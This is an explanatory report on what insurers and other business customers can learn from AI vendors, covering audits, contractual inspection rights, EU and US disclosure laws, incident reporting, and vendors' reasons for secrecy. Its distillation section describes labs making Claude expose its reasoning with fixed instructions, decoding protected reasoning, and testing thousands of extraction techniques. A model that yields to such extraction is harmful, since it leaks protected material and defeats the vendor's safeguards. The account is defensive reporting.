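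A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. To test a rule that former employees lose access within a day, for example, the auditor might pick 25 people who left and check when the vendor closed their accounts. The report lists each test and any exceptions, so the insurer can learn much more from it than from a logo on a website.

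The officer should look at three parts of the auditor's report first. The system description shows whether the report covers the product the insurer uses. The section on other suppliers shows whether the auditor examined the cloud host. The list of customer responsibilities shows which controls work only if the insurer does its part, such as removing former employees' access.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certification body checks whether a vendor has policies for AI, assigns responsibility for them, assesses risks and effects on people, manages its suppliers and corrects problems. The body normally returns every year and repeats the full assessment every three years. The certificate covers only the activities named in its scope, which may be only part of the vendor's business.

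Neither document gives a failure rate, because the auditors examine the vendor's organisation and have no insurance claims with known correct answers to run through the model. "Processing integrity" generally concerns whether a system processes data completely and as specified, and a system can do both and still wrongly refuse a claim.

A control can also work as described while the product gets worse. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful in March 2026 had passed human and automated code reviews, so an auditor checking whether Anthropic reviewed its code changes would have recorded a pass for that change.

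These reports are more useful for questions about data. An auditor can inspect parts of a company that customers can't, and could test whether every internal tool that displays prompts also creates an access event. That would address the main weakness of the signed log, but only if the vendor included this control in the audit. The insurer should ask for this test specifically, since a general SOC 2 report may not mention it.

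### Contractual rights to inspect

Some companies have a legal basis for an inspection. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a contract with a company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf must provide for audits, including inspections. Vendors' standard terms usually let the vendor offer its existing reports first. They then allow an inspection only under conditions such as advance notice, a limit on frequency and payment by the customer. Because this right concerns the protection of personal data, it would help the insurer find out who could open the policyholder's file, but it would not entitle the insurer to examine how the developer trained the model.

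Vendors have a good case against letting every customer in. Thousands of customers share the same servers, so an inspector sent by one of them might see another's data. Each visit would also give another person detailed knowledge of the vendor's defences, which would be valuable to an attacker. If a vendor had 10,000 business customers and each sent auditors for one day a year, it would have 40 visits every working day. One thorough audit whose results all customers can read is cheaper, and probably better than most of the 10,000 separate ones would be.

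This argument works well for questions that all customers share, such as whether former employees lose access, but it is weaker for questions that only one customer has. After a suspected leak of policyholders' data, the insurer needs to know what happened to its own files in a particular week, and last year's SOC 2 report won't include that. The vendor also pays the auditor and chooses much of the scope. A reasonable compromise is to accept shared reports for routine checks and keep the right to a specific investigation after a serious incident.

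Financial firms in the EU have stronger rights under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers most insurers as well as banks. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to include "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the firm, an auditor it appoints, and its regulator. The vendor must cooperate with on-site inspections. Claims handling is very likely an important function for an insurer, so an EU insurer could not simply accept a vendor's standard terms for its claims agent.

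DORA also takes account of the vendors' objection by letting the parties agree on another form of assurance where an inspection would affect other customers' rights. Financial firms can share an audit, and can use certificates and the vendor's own audit reports. But under detailed EU rules adopted in 2024, they may not rely on those certificates and reports alone over time for important services.

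Even an unrestricted right to inspect covers only the company that signed the contract. If the insurer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, its contract is with AWS, which runs the model. Inspecting AWS could show who can read the prompts, but it would reveal little about how Anthropic tested Claude, because AWS did not do that testing. Regulators face a similar limit. In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities named the first 19 technology providers that they consider critical to the financial sector and will oversee directly. The list included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

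### When the vendor won't open the model

Banks were buying models whose code vendors kept secret long before they used language models. In 2011 guidance on model risk that shaped banks' practice for years, US regulators accepted that a vendor might not reveal its code, but still expected banks to manage bought models by the same principles as their own. Banks were to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had developed and tested the model and of the model's limits, then validate their own use of the model and compare its results with actual outcomes. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority took a similar approach in a 2023 statement.

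The US guidance suggested that banks rely more on sensitivity analysis when they couldn't see inside a model. This means changing one input and observing how the output changes, as the officer can do with the old and current policies. The guidance also told banks to plan for losing a vendor. For a company that rents a model, that means knowing how it would process claims if the developer retired the model at 60 days' notice and the replacement did worse.

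Testing a model by varying its inputs was easier with older models. A credit-scoring model might have 30 inputs and one output, so a bank could vary each input in turn. An AI agent that handles insurance claims reads whole documents, and nobody can test every possible wording. The insurer can still test details that should never affect the agent's decision, such as a policyholder's surname, and details that always should, such as the date the cover ended.

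*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, turns similar advice into checks for someone auditing the customer. The auditor confirms that the customer's purchasing policies and contracts include audit requirements for vendors. An independent assessment must also cover the customer's own use of AI at least once a year, because the customer should not rely solely on its vendor's audits. At the insurer, such an assessment could reveal that the policy database held two versions of the same policy, which an audit of the AI vendor would miss.

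Under the guidelines, auditors should also ask how the customer responds when a vendor updates or retrains a model, and whether vendors must prove that they have fixed a reported problem. If the customer decides to leave a problem unfixed for now, it should formally record that someone accepted the risk. These checks give the insurer no power over a vendor that has already signed a contract without audit rights. The insurer should use them before signing or at renewal, when it can still ask for a right to investigate incidents, for access events on every product its staff use, and for a SOC 2 report that covers those products.

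## What must vendors tell business customers by law?

A vendor can refuse a customer's request for information unless a law requires disclosure. In the EU, the developer of a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, must already give documentation to companies that build AI systems on it. From December 2027, companies that sell AI for certain sensitive uses will also have to state how accurate it is. The United States has no general disclosure rule, only a Colorado law that starts in January 2027, instructions to federal agencies on what to ask of their suppliers, and a rule on hospital software that is about to lose its main disclosure requirement.

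None of these laws would give the risk officer an error rate for storm-damage claims, but some would give the insurer other useful information, depending on what each AI system does and who built it.

### The EU's strictest duties don't cover storm damage

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. The only insurance uses listed are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

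An agent that sorts home insurance claims is therefore not on the list, even though a wrong refusal could leave a family unable to repair its roof. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Guidelines can only interpret the list, and adding a use to it requires a separate legal act.

Suppose the insurer also buys a tool that prices health cover for individual customers. An application maker built the tool on another company's model. The tool would be high-risk, so the insurer would gain rights to information about the tool that it lacks for the claims agent.

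The duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It set a later date of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Logs, instructions and the customer's own duties

Under the Act, an AI system's provider is the company that develops it and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. For the pricing tool, the application maker is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. Three articles set out what each must do.

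Under Article 12, the tool must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and major changes, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The article sets a minimum list of fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether the log must contain the text of prompts and answers. A pricing tool that recorded the time and the price, but not the medical details behind it, might meet the article's wording and still leave an investigator without the evidence.

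Article 13 would be the most useful to a buyer. The provider must supply instructions that include the system's intended purpose, limitations and level of accuracy, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. The provider must also name the accuracy measures it used, describe known circumstances that could lower accuracy, explain how to collect and interpret the logs and, where appropriate, report how the system performs for particular groups of people. Because the Act puts the instructions for most Annex III systems in a public EU database, the insurer could compare several pricing tools before buying one.

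But the provider chooses the measures and runs the tests. It could state the average error across all customers, from which the insurer could learn little about errors for 70-year-olds with diabetes. As with Epic's sepsis tool, the buyer would still have to test the product on its own cases.

Under Article 26, the insurer, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the tool works. It must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs that the provider controls. OpenAI deletes its compliance logs after 30 days. If the vendor of a high-risk system did the same with its logs, the customer would probably have to download them continuously to meet the six-month minimum.

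Six months is a short time in insurance, because a customer might challenge a price after eight months, when both companies might have lawfully deleted the record. Other laws can require longer storage, and the Act makes the logs part of the records that insurers and banks already keep under financial services law. Those firms can also meet the monitoring duty by following the financial rules on internal governance, so this part of the Act may change less for an insurer than for a recruitment agency.

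National authorities will enforce these duties, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the duties instead when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system built on it, except for systems that financial institutions provide in connection with their regulated services. A customer that gets poor instructions can complain to an authority but doesn't receive the money from any fine.

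The law leaves a large gap for older products. If the application maker first sells the pricing tool in November 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply until the maker significantly changes the tool's design. According to the Omnibus's preamble, further copies of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. An insurer that buys such a tool in 2028 might therefore have no legal right to an accuracy figure and would have to ask for one in the contract.

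### What the model's developer already owes

The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, and keep it up to date. The documentation must enable those companies to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties.

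The European Commission's *Annex 12* sets the minimum content:

- The tasks the developer intends the model to do, and the kinds of system it suits.
- The acceptable use policy, the licence and the release date.
- The model's architecture and number of parameters.
- The format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and how the model works with outside software.
- The type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected and cleaned it.

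The list doesn't include test scores, error rates or known failures. The general duty to explain the model's limitations might cover some of these, but a developer could argue that a few paragraphs of description are enough. The insurer would therefore have no clear right to know how often the model misreads a table. It would have a right to know how many parameters the model has, but that is of little use to a claims department.

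A company's right to documentation under Article 53 depends on whether it built the AI system or bought it. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use, so the insurer is very likely the provider of the claims agent that its engineers built on an API. As the provider, it can ask the model's developer for the Annex XII documents, even though the agent isn't high-risk. The insurer is only a deployer of the staff assistant, which it buys by the seat, so Article 53 doesn't entitle it to any documentation for that system, even if the assistant runs on the same model.

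The documentation also may not reach the customer, because Article 53 requires a developer to give it to the maker of the health pricing tool but does not require that maker to pass it on to the insurer.

| EU duty | Storm-damage claims agent, built by the insurer | Staff assistant, bought by the seat | Health pricing tool, bought from an application maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Does not apply | Does not apply | From 2 December 2027 |
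| Instructions with accuracy (Article 13) | Does not apply | Does not apply | From 2 December 2027, to the insurer |
| Monitoring and log retention (Article 26) | Does not apply | Does not apply | From 2 December 2027, by the insurer |
| Documentation of the model (Article 53) | Now, to the insurer | Nothing for the insurer | Now, to the application maker |

A company that trains a bought model further on its own data doesn't automatically take on the developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes the provider of a model only in exceptional cases. The insurer could adapt a model to its claims and normally remain a customer legally.

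Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Some of the most detailed items, such as those on computing power and energy, are for authorities only.

Developers that sign this chapter also promise to publish contact details for requests. Except in unusual circumstances, they promise to answer within 14 days when a company needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act. This promise may be more useful to the insurer than the form, because the insurer's engineers could ask whether the developer knows of problems with long policy documents, a question the form doesn't include.

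Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets companies that build on a model complain to the AI Office if they think its developer has broken the rules, which gives the insurer some leverage if a developer ignores its request. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so a developer can give a short answer and cite confidentiality.

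### Using a general tool for a high-risk job

If the insurer's staff started using the workspace assistant to set prices for health cover, this change of purpose would make the insurer the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. The insurer could hardly state the system's accuracy or document its design without the vendor's help.

The Omnibus specifies that the help the original vendor must give includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes" and access for testing. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring a vendor to tell a business customer how its product fails.

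But a vendor can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use would probably be enough. Vendors of general-purpose assistants have a strong reason to add one, so few customers are likely to benefit from the duty.

A different paragraph applies if the insurer builds its own health pricing tool on an API. The insurer and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the insurer needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies this paragraph covers. The paragraph has no such escape clause, although a developer could refuse to sell its model for this purpose. The Omnibus also made breaches of both paragraphs punishable by fines, and both start to apply in December 2027.

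### Colorado covers more kinds of insurance

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

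*Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) lists insurance among the areas the law covers and doesn't limit it to life and health cover. If refusing a claim counts as one of the important decisions, the claims agent would fall under Colorado's law but not the EU's high-risk rules. The workspace assistant might also fall under Colorado's law, since the handler read its summary before signing the refusal.

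Colorado's new AI law concentrates on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Its documentation duties should help companies that buy AI tools, but much of the law covers those companies' own duties to consumers. An insurer that must explain a refusal to a policyholder has good reason to demand an explanation from its vendor first. The law is part of Colorado's consumer protection statute, which the state attorney general enforces.

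The replacement is considerably weaker than the 2024 law. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The 2024 law would also have required developers who discovered that their system had probably caused such discrimination to warn all known business customers within 90 days. AI law rarely requires vendors to warn customers directly, and this requirement was repealed before any customer received a warning.

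### What federal agencies must ask for

The US government gets information from AI vendors through its contracts. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memorandum M-26-04 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), specifies what agencies are to obtain when they buy language models. Its main purpose is to carry out President Trump's order against ideological bias in AI, but the documents it calls for are also useful for other purposes.

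At a minimum, an agency should get:

1. The vendor's acceptable use policy.
2. A system card, or a similar document such as a model card or data card.
3. Guidance for the people who will use the product.
4. A way for those people to report unacceptable answers.

For some purchases, agencies can also ask about the vendor's training methods, hidden instructions, bias tests and administrator settings. They can ask what a reseller or application maker has changed in the developer's model, which addresses the problem Cursor's customers had when the company didn't say whose model it had used.

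Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance exempts some products, such as models that a contractor uses only for incidental administrative work, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Agencies enforce the terms like any other contract terms, and in serious cases can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the product. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* reports that the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

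Writing in *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts. An agency could therefore receive a full set of documents, and know more than many private customers do, but still have no independent evidence that the documents are accurate.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has proposed a contract clause of its own. The first draft, dated 6 March 2026, covered performance standards and changes to products, and would have overridden vendors' terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Contractors reacted immediately, and GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. The revision changed the clause's title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data within language model systems. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, according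 to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

The private insurer has no right to any of the documents these rules require. But a vendor that has already written a model card for a federal agency can give the insurer a copy with almost no extra work, so the insurer should ask for one.

### Hospitals are about to lose a label

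US hospitals have had the most specific rule. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to show users the tool's 31 "source attributes". These cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it, its performance, and how its maker validated and maintains it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the maker had to write the information in plain language and put it on the screen or behind a link.

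The rule worked through certification. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so a maker that ignored the rule risked losing them as customers. The information went to the tool's users as well as to the regulator. A doctor who doubted a sepsis alert could check whether anyone had tested the tool on patients from another hospital.

On 28 October 2026, ONC, the federal office that runs the certification scheme, published a final rule that withdraws the requirement. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December, except for a few parts that take effect on 1 January 2027. The requirement is therefore still formally in force in early December.

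ONC first proposed removing 34 of the scheme's 60 criteria and ultimately removed 14. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that the final rule still eliminated the source attributes, often called AI model cards. Makers can still publish the information voluntarily, but a hospital that wants a guarantee can write the 31 items into its next contract.

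### Who hears about serious incidents?

When an AI product causes harm at one company, other companies that use it would like to know. Most incident-reporting rules don't tell them.

| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | A national authority or the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The model's developer | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
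| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| EU data protection law | A vendor that handles personal data for a customer | The customer |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died. Serious incidents include grave harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A single wrongly refused claim would probably not count as a serious incident.

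Customers must also give vendors information. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. The provider may therefore receive reports from 50 customers, each of which knows only about its own case.

Customers can learn of a breach of the Act in two ways. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must correct or withdraw it and, where applicable, inform deployers. And when the AI Office decides that a company has broken the rules on AI systems, it must publish the decision and name the company. The first duty would not cover a system that meets every requirement but still makes costly mistakes. The second applies only after an investigation, which is too late for a customer using the product in the meantime.

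California's law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so customers will see only anonymised annual summaries. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also directs reports to the state. Both laws cover catastrophic dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, so neither requires developers to report widespread errors in insurance decisions.

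The laws that do require notice to customers cover data and services. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer must tell that customer about a data breach without undue delay, and DORA requires notice of developments that could seriously affect an important service. A vendor would therefore have to tell the insurer promptly if thieves stole the storm-damage claim from its server, but none of these rules would clearly require it to report a discovery that its model had been misreading exclusion clauses since March.

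### The dispute over cost and trade secrets

Industry's main objection to disclosure rules is their cost, and lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have partly accepted it. The European Union explains in the preamble to the Omnibus that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and that keeping the original date could have significantly increased companies' costs. This is a good reason to delay a duty, because a company can't sensibly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. The EU kept the requirement to provide the accuracy figures, and its reasons for the delay don't suggest that buyers would find them useless.

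ONC claimed more broadly that its certification rules take up time that software makers could spend on their customers, and keep competitors out of the market. Pennic puts the savings from the whole package of changes at $1.55 billion. Most of those changes have nothing to do with AI, so the figure doesn't show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the changes.

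ONC also argued that the cards had no demonstrated clinical benefit, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. But the cards had existed for only about a year when ONC proposed dropping them, and although busy doctors may well have ignored them, a hospital can still use one when choosing a tool. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. The comparison is apt because food labels help buyers who read them and also discourage makers from selling products whose labels would embarrass them.

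The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) objected that the withdrawal would weaken oversight just as hospitals were adopting more AI. Without a rule, work also shifts from makers to hospitals. A maker that sells to 500 hospitals has to write a card only once, but without the card each hospital has to ask the same questions, and the smaller ones may lack the staff to ask them or the bargaining power to get an answer.

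Trade secrets are a stronger objection to some disclosures than to others. A detailed account of a model's architecture or training data could help a competitor build a rival product. An error rate on a described set of tasks or a list of known failures reveals much less about how the developer built the model, though a list of failures might help attackers. The rules also offer some protection. The AI Act requires authorities to keep the documents they obtain confidential, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and under the White House memorandum, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights.

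Annex XII, the EU's minimum list of what model developers must disclose, includes the architecture and training data, which developers have the best reasons to protect, but leaves out error rates, which business customers need most. Adding test results and known failures to the list would create little extra work for developers, because they already test their models before release. Providing this information would be harder for a small application maker that has never measured its product's accuracy. But the maker of a product that sets people's health insurance prices should measure its accuracy before selling it.

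## Why do vendors withhold or lack this information?

A vendor may withhold information or not have it. The insurer can bargain for a document that exists. But if nobody has measured how often the claims agent refuses valid claims, the vendor can't supply that figure until someone measures it, even if the contract requires it.

| Information the risk officer wants | Does the vendor have it? | Likely reasons the customer lacks it |
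|---|---|---|
| The model's full reasoning about the refused claim | Yes, at least when the model answers | Competitors could train on it |
| Changes to hidden instructions, routing and filters | Yes | Trade secrets, security, cost of support |
| Results of the vendor's own tests | Yes, if it ran any | Trade secrets, fear of liability |
| The share of valid claims that the agent refuses | No | The vendor doesn't learn which claims were valid |

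### Competitors can train on a model's reasoning

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to one model and trains another on the answers. Developers often do this openly, for example to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model, but vendors object when a competitor does it secretly and against their terms. Written reasoning is especially useful to a copier because it shows the steps that led to an answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers copying reasoning one of the most urgent forms of the problem.

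The early accusations came with little public evidence. In January 2025 OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A year later OpenAI accused DeepSeek again in a memo to a US congressional committee, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Chinese Rival DeepSeek Distilled US AI Models*.

Anthropic has since published much more. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven labs based in China. Alibaba ran the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer,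 and Alibaba used the results to help train its Qwen models.

Encryption did not fully protect the reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the signatures that came with Claude's answers, opened new sessions, and got Claude to convert them back into readable text. Another lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes operators who also obtained protected reasoning by manipulating the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

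Both companies then tightened their defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new methods cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99%. O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

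### What copying doesn't explain

Vendors that hide a model's full reasoning still give customers summaries, which a competitor can train on. OpenAI tested whether hiding the full text still helps by training smaller models on coding and defensive security work. O'Shei reports that models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, which supports OpenAI's decision to withhold the full text.

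How much the copying has helped Chinese developers is harder to establish. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that a proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data. CNAS relies mainly on the effort companies put into copying to infer that it is worthwhile. The counts of exchanges also come from the vendors, which gain commercially if lawmakers act against their competitors. Still, vendors have good reason to guard the text even if they don't know exactly how much they lose from copying.

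Vendors also cite safety. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November 2026, presents copying as a safety issue, and Anthropic warns that a copied model doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. The safety and commercial arguments support the same policy, so a customer can't infer from it which matters more to the vendor.

Neither argument explains why a vendor would withhold anything except reasoning and answers. A competitor can't train a model on the fact that an agent misreads 3% of exclusion clauses, or on a notice that the hidden instructions have changed.

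Vendors have some reason to withhold raw reasoning from established business customers, though less than they have for anonymous accounts. Anthropic reports that people copying its models also used API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and that some resellers recorded their users' exchanges and sold them. Each company that can retrieve raw reasoning gives thieves another place to get it. That is a good reason not to send every customer the full text by default, but a much weaker reason to deny an investigator the few thousand tokens behind one disputed refusal, since the copying campaigns needed hundreds of thousands of exchanges or more.

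These defences also disadvantage honest customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even if the model never answers. At that rate, an insurer that sent 10,000 legitimate requests, one per claim, would have fewer than ten wrongly flagged.

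The defences also make some investigations harder. If someone edits an earlier message in a conversation, OpenAI's API now drops the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic introduced a similar restriction for new API accounts with Fable 5.1. The risk officer can still rerun the storm-damage claim from the beginning with a different policy, but can't change one message halfway through and keep the model's original reasoning.

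*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes giving users reasoning that another model has rewritten to make it less useful for training. The insurer could read this version but, as with a summary, couldn't compare it with the original.

### Trade secrets, security and support

A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A vendor's hidden instructions, training methods and routing rules can all qualify. Its test results may too, because a list of failed approaches would save a competitor time.

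But a company can share a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement without giving up its legal protection. Trade secrecy is therefore a better explanation for keeping a document off the vendor's website than for withholding it from a customer that has signed such an agreement. The vendor can reply that a secret shared with thousands of customers will leak. That is true of a model's architecture, but a leak matters less for an error rate on insurance documents, because a competitor would gain little from it.

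The security argument has better evidence, because attackers compare vendors' weaknesses. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its staff judged those models' safeguards weaker. A public description of how each filter works would have made that choice easier. Anthropic published only a small sample of the extraction techniques it had seen.

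Ordinary mistakes are less sensitive, though a fraudster could exploit knowing which phrases in a damage report make an AI agent approve a payment. The vendor could fix such a flaw before describing it, as software companies routinely do with security holes. Security is therefore often a reason to delay disclosure, but rarely a reason to withhold the information permanently.

There is little public evidence on the cost of support, but the worry is plausible, because a notice that customers can't interpret could produce thousands of questions. For example, a customer who asked about every new value of OpenAI's configuration code would have contacted the help desk repeatedly. Publishing a clear account of a change that affects answers should cost much less, since the vendor writes it once for everyone. It might also reduce questions from customers who have noticed a problem and are looking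 for a fault in their own software.

### A published failure rate can become evidence

A vendor that publishes a failure rate gives regulators and unhappy customers a specific claim to check. Texas challenged Pieces Technologies over its advertised error rate. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains that the state relied on its general ban on deceptive trade practices, not a special AI law, and that many other states have similar bans. A competitor that promised only "reliable summaries" would have been harder to challenge, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a vendor to avoid numbers.

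However, Texas objected to the Pieces figure because the state thought it was too good to be true. An accurate error rate of 3%, with "error" clearly defined, would not have drawn the same objection. Disclosing a weakness can also protect a vendor, which is one reason drug makers list side effects. A customer who knew of the weakness and ignored it has less to complain about.

Developers also publish some results that could embarrass them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on deception and a change log. OpenAI's lawyers would presumably have removed the deception section if liability were the only concern. But a laboratory test of deception is safer to publish than a failure rate for customers' work, because a customer with a wrongly refused claim can't easily connect its loss to the test.

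The same fear can discourage a vendor from measuring its product's errors. Suppose an application maker finds that its product misreads one exclusion clause in 20 and tells nobody. If a customer later sues, the customer could use the maker's own test report to show that it knew. A maker that never ran the test has no such report, although a court might ask why it sold a claims tool without testing it. A buyer couldn't tell whether the maker chose not to test or had no way to.

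### Failures that the vendor can't see

Suppose the agent refused the storm-damage claim because its search returned the old policy. An engineer at the vendor who read the whole exchange would conclude that the model had worked correctly. Only the insurer's records show that the policyholder had a newer policy, and the complaint that revealed the error went to the insurer weeks later.

Besides the prompt and the AI's answer, the vendor would therefore need the correct decision, which customers rarely send. Many tasks, such as improving the opening of a letter, have no single correct answer.

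Often the developer can't see the exchange either, as when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The host has the text, but CNAS notes that the host's privacy commitments may limit how its own staff use it, and that its security, safety and commercial teams may each hold only part of the relevant information. CNAS is writing about detecting copying, but an engineer looking for wrong answers would face the same barriers.

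Customers asked for much of the privacy that limits what vendors can see. An insurer that insists on zero data retention can't expect the vendor to study cases where the model wrongly refused its requests. Privacy rules also slowed Anthropic's search for the faults that degraded Claude in 2025.

General tests don't fill the gap, because they average over many subjects. Suppose a developer tests each new model on 5,000 questions, 50 of them about exclusions in insurance policies. If accuracy on those 50 falls from 90% to 60%, the model gets 15 more questions wrong and its overall score drops by 0.3 percentage points. The developer would probably put that down to chance, particularly if the model had improved at mathematics, even though the update could do the insurer serious harm.

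Vendors could learn more about their customers' results. A company that sells a claims tool to 100 insurers could ask each for a small sample of decisions that experts have checked, with names removed. Lack of access is a fair explanation from a developer whose model does many different jobs, but a weak one from an application maker whose product does only one.

### When buyers can't judge quality

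In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. The same reasoning applies to insurance claims tools. Suppose a good tool is worth $100,000 a year to an insurer and costs its vendor $75,000 to provide, while a poor one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. If half the tools are good and buyers can't tell which, a buyer should pay no more than the average value, $70,000. At that price the good vendor loses $5,000 on each sale, so it can leave the market or save money by testing less. Once buyers expect only poor tools, they won't pay more than $40,000.

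Benchmarks only partly solve the problem. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a simulated AI market with two kinds of bad product. The first kind is less accurate on tests, while the second matches the good products' test scores but does worse on new cases because of poorer data. A buyer who compared only test scores would mistake the second kind for good products.

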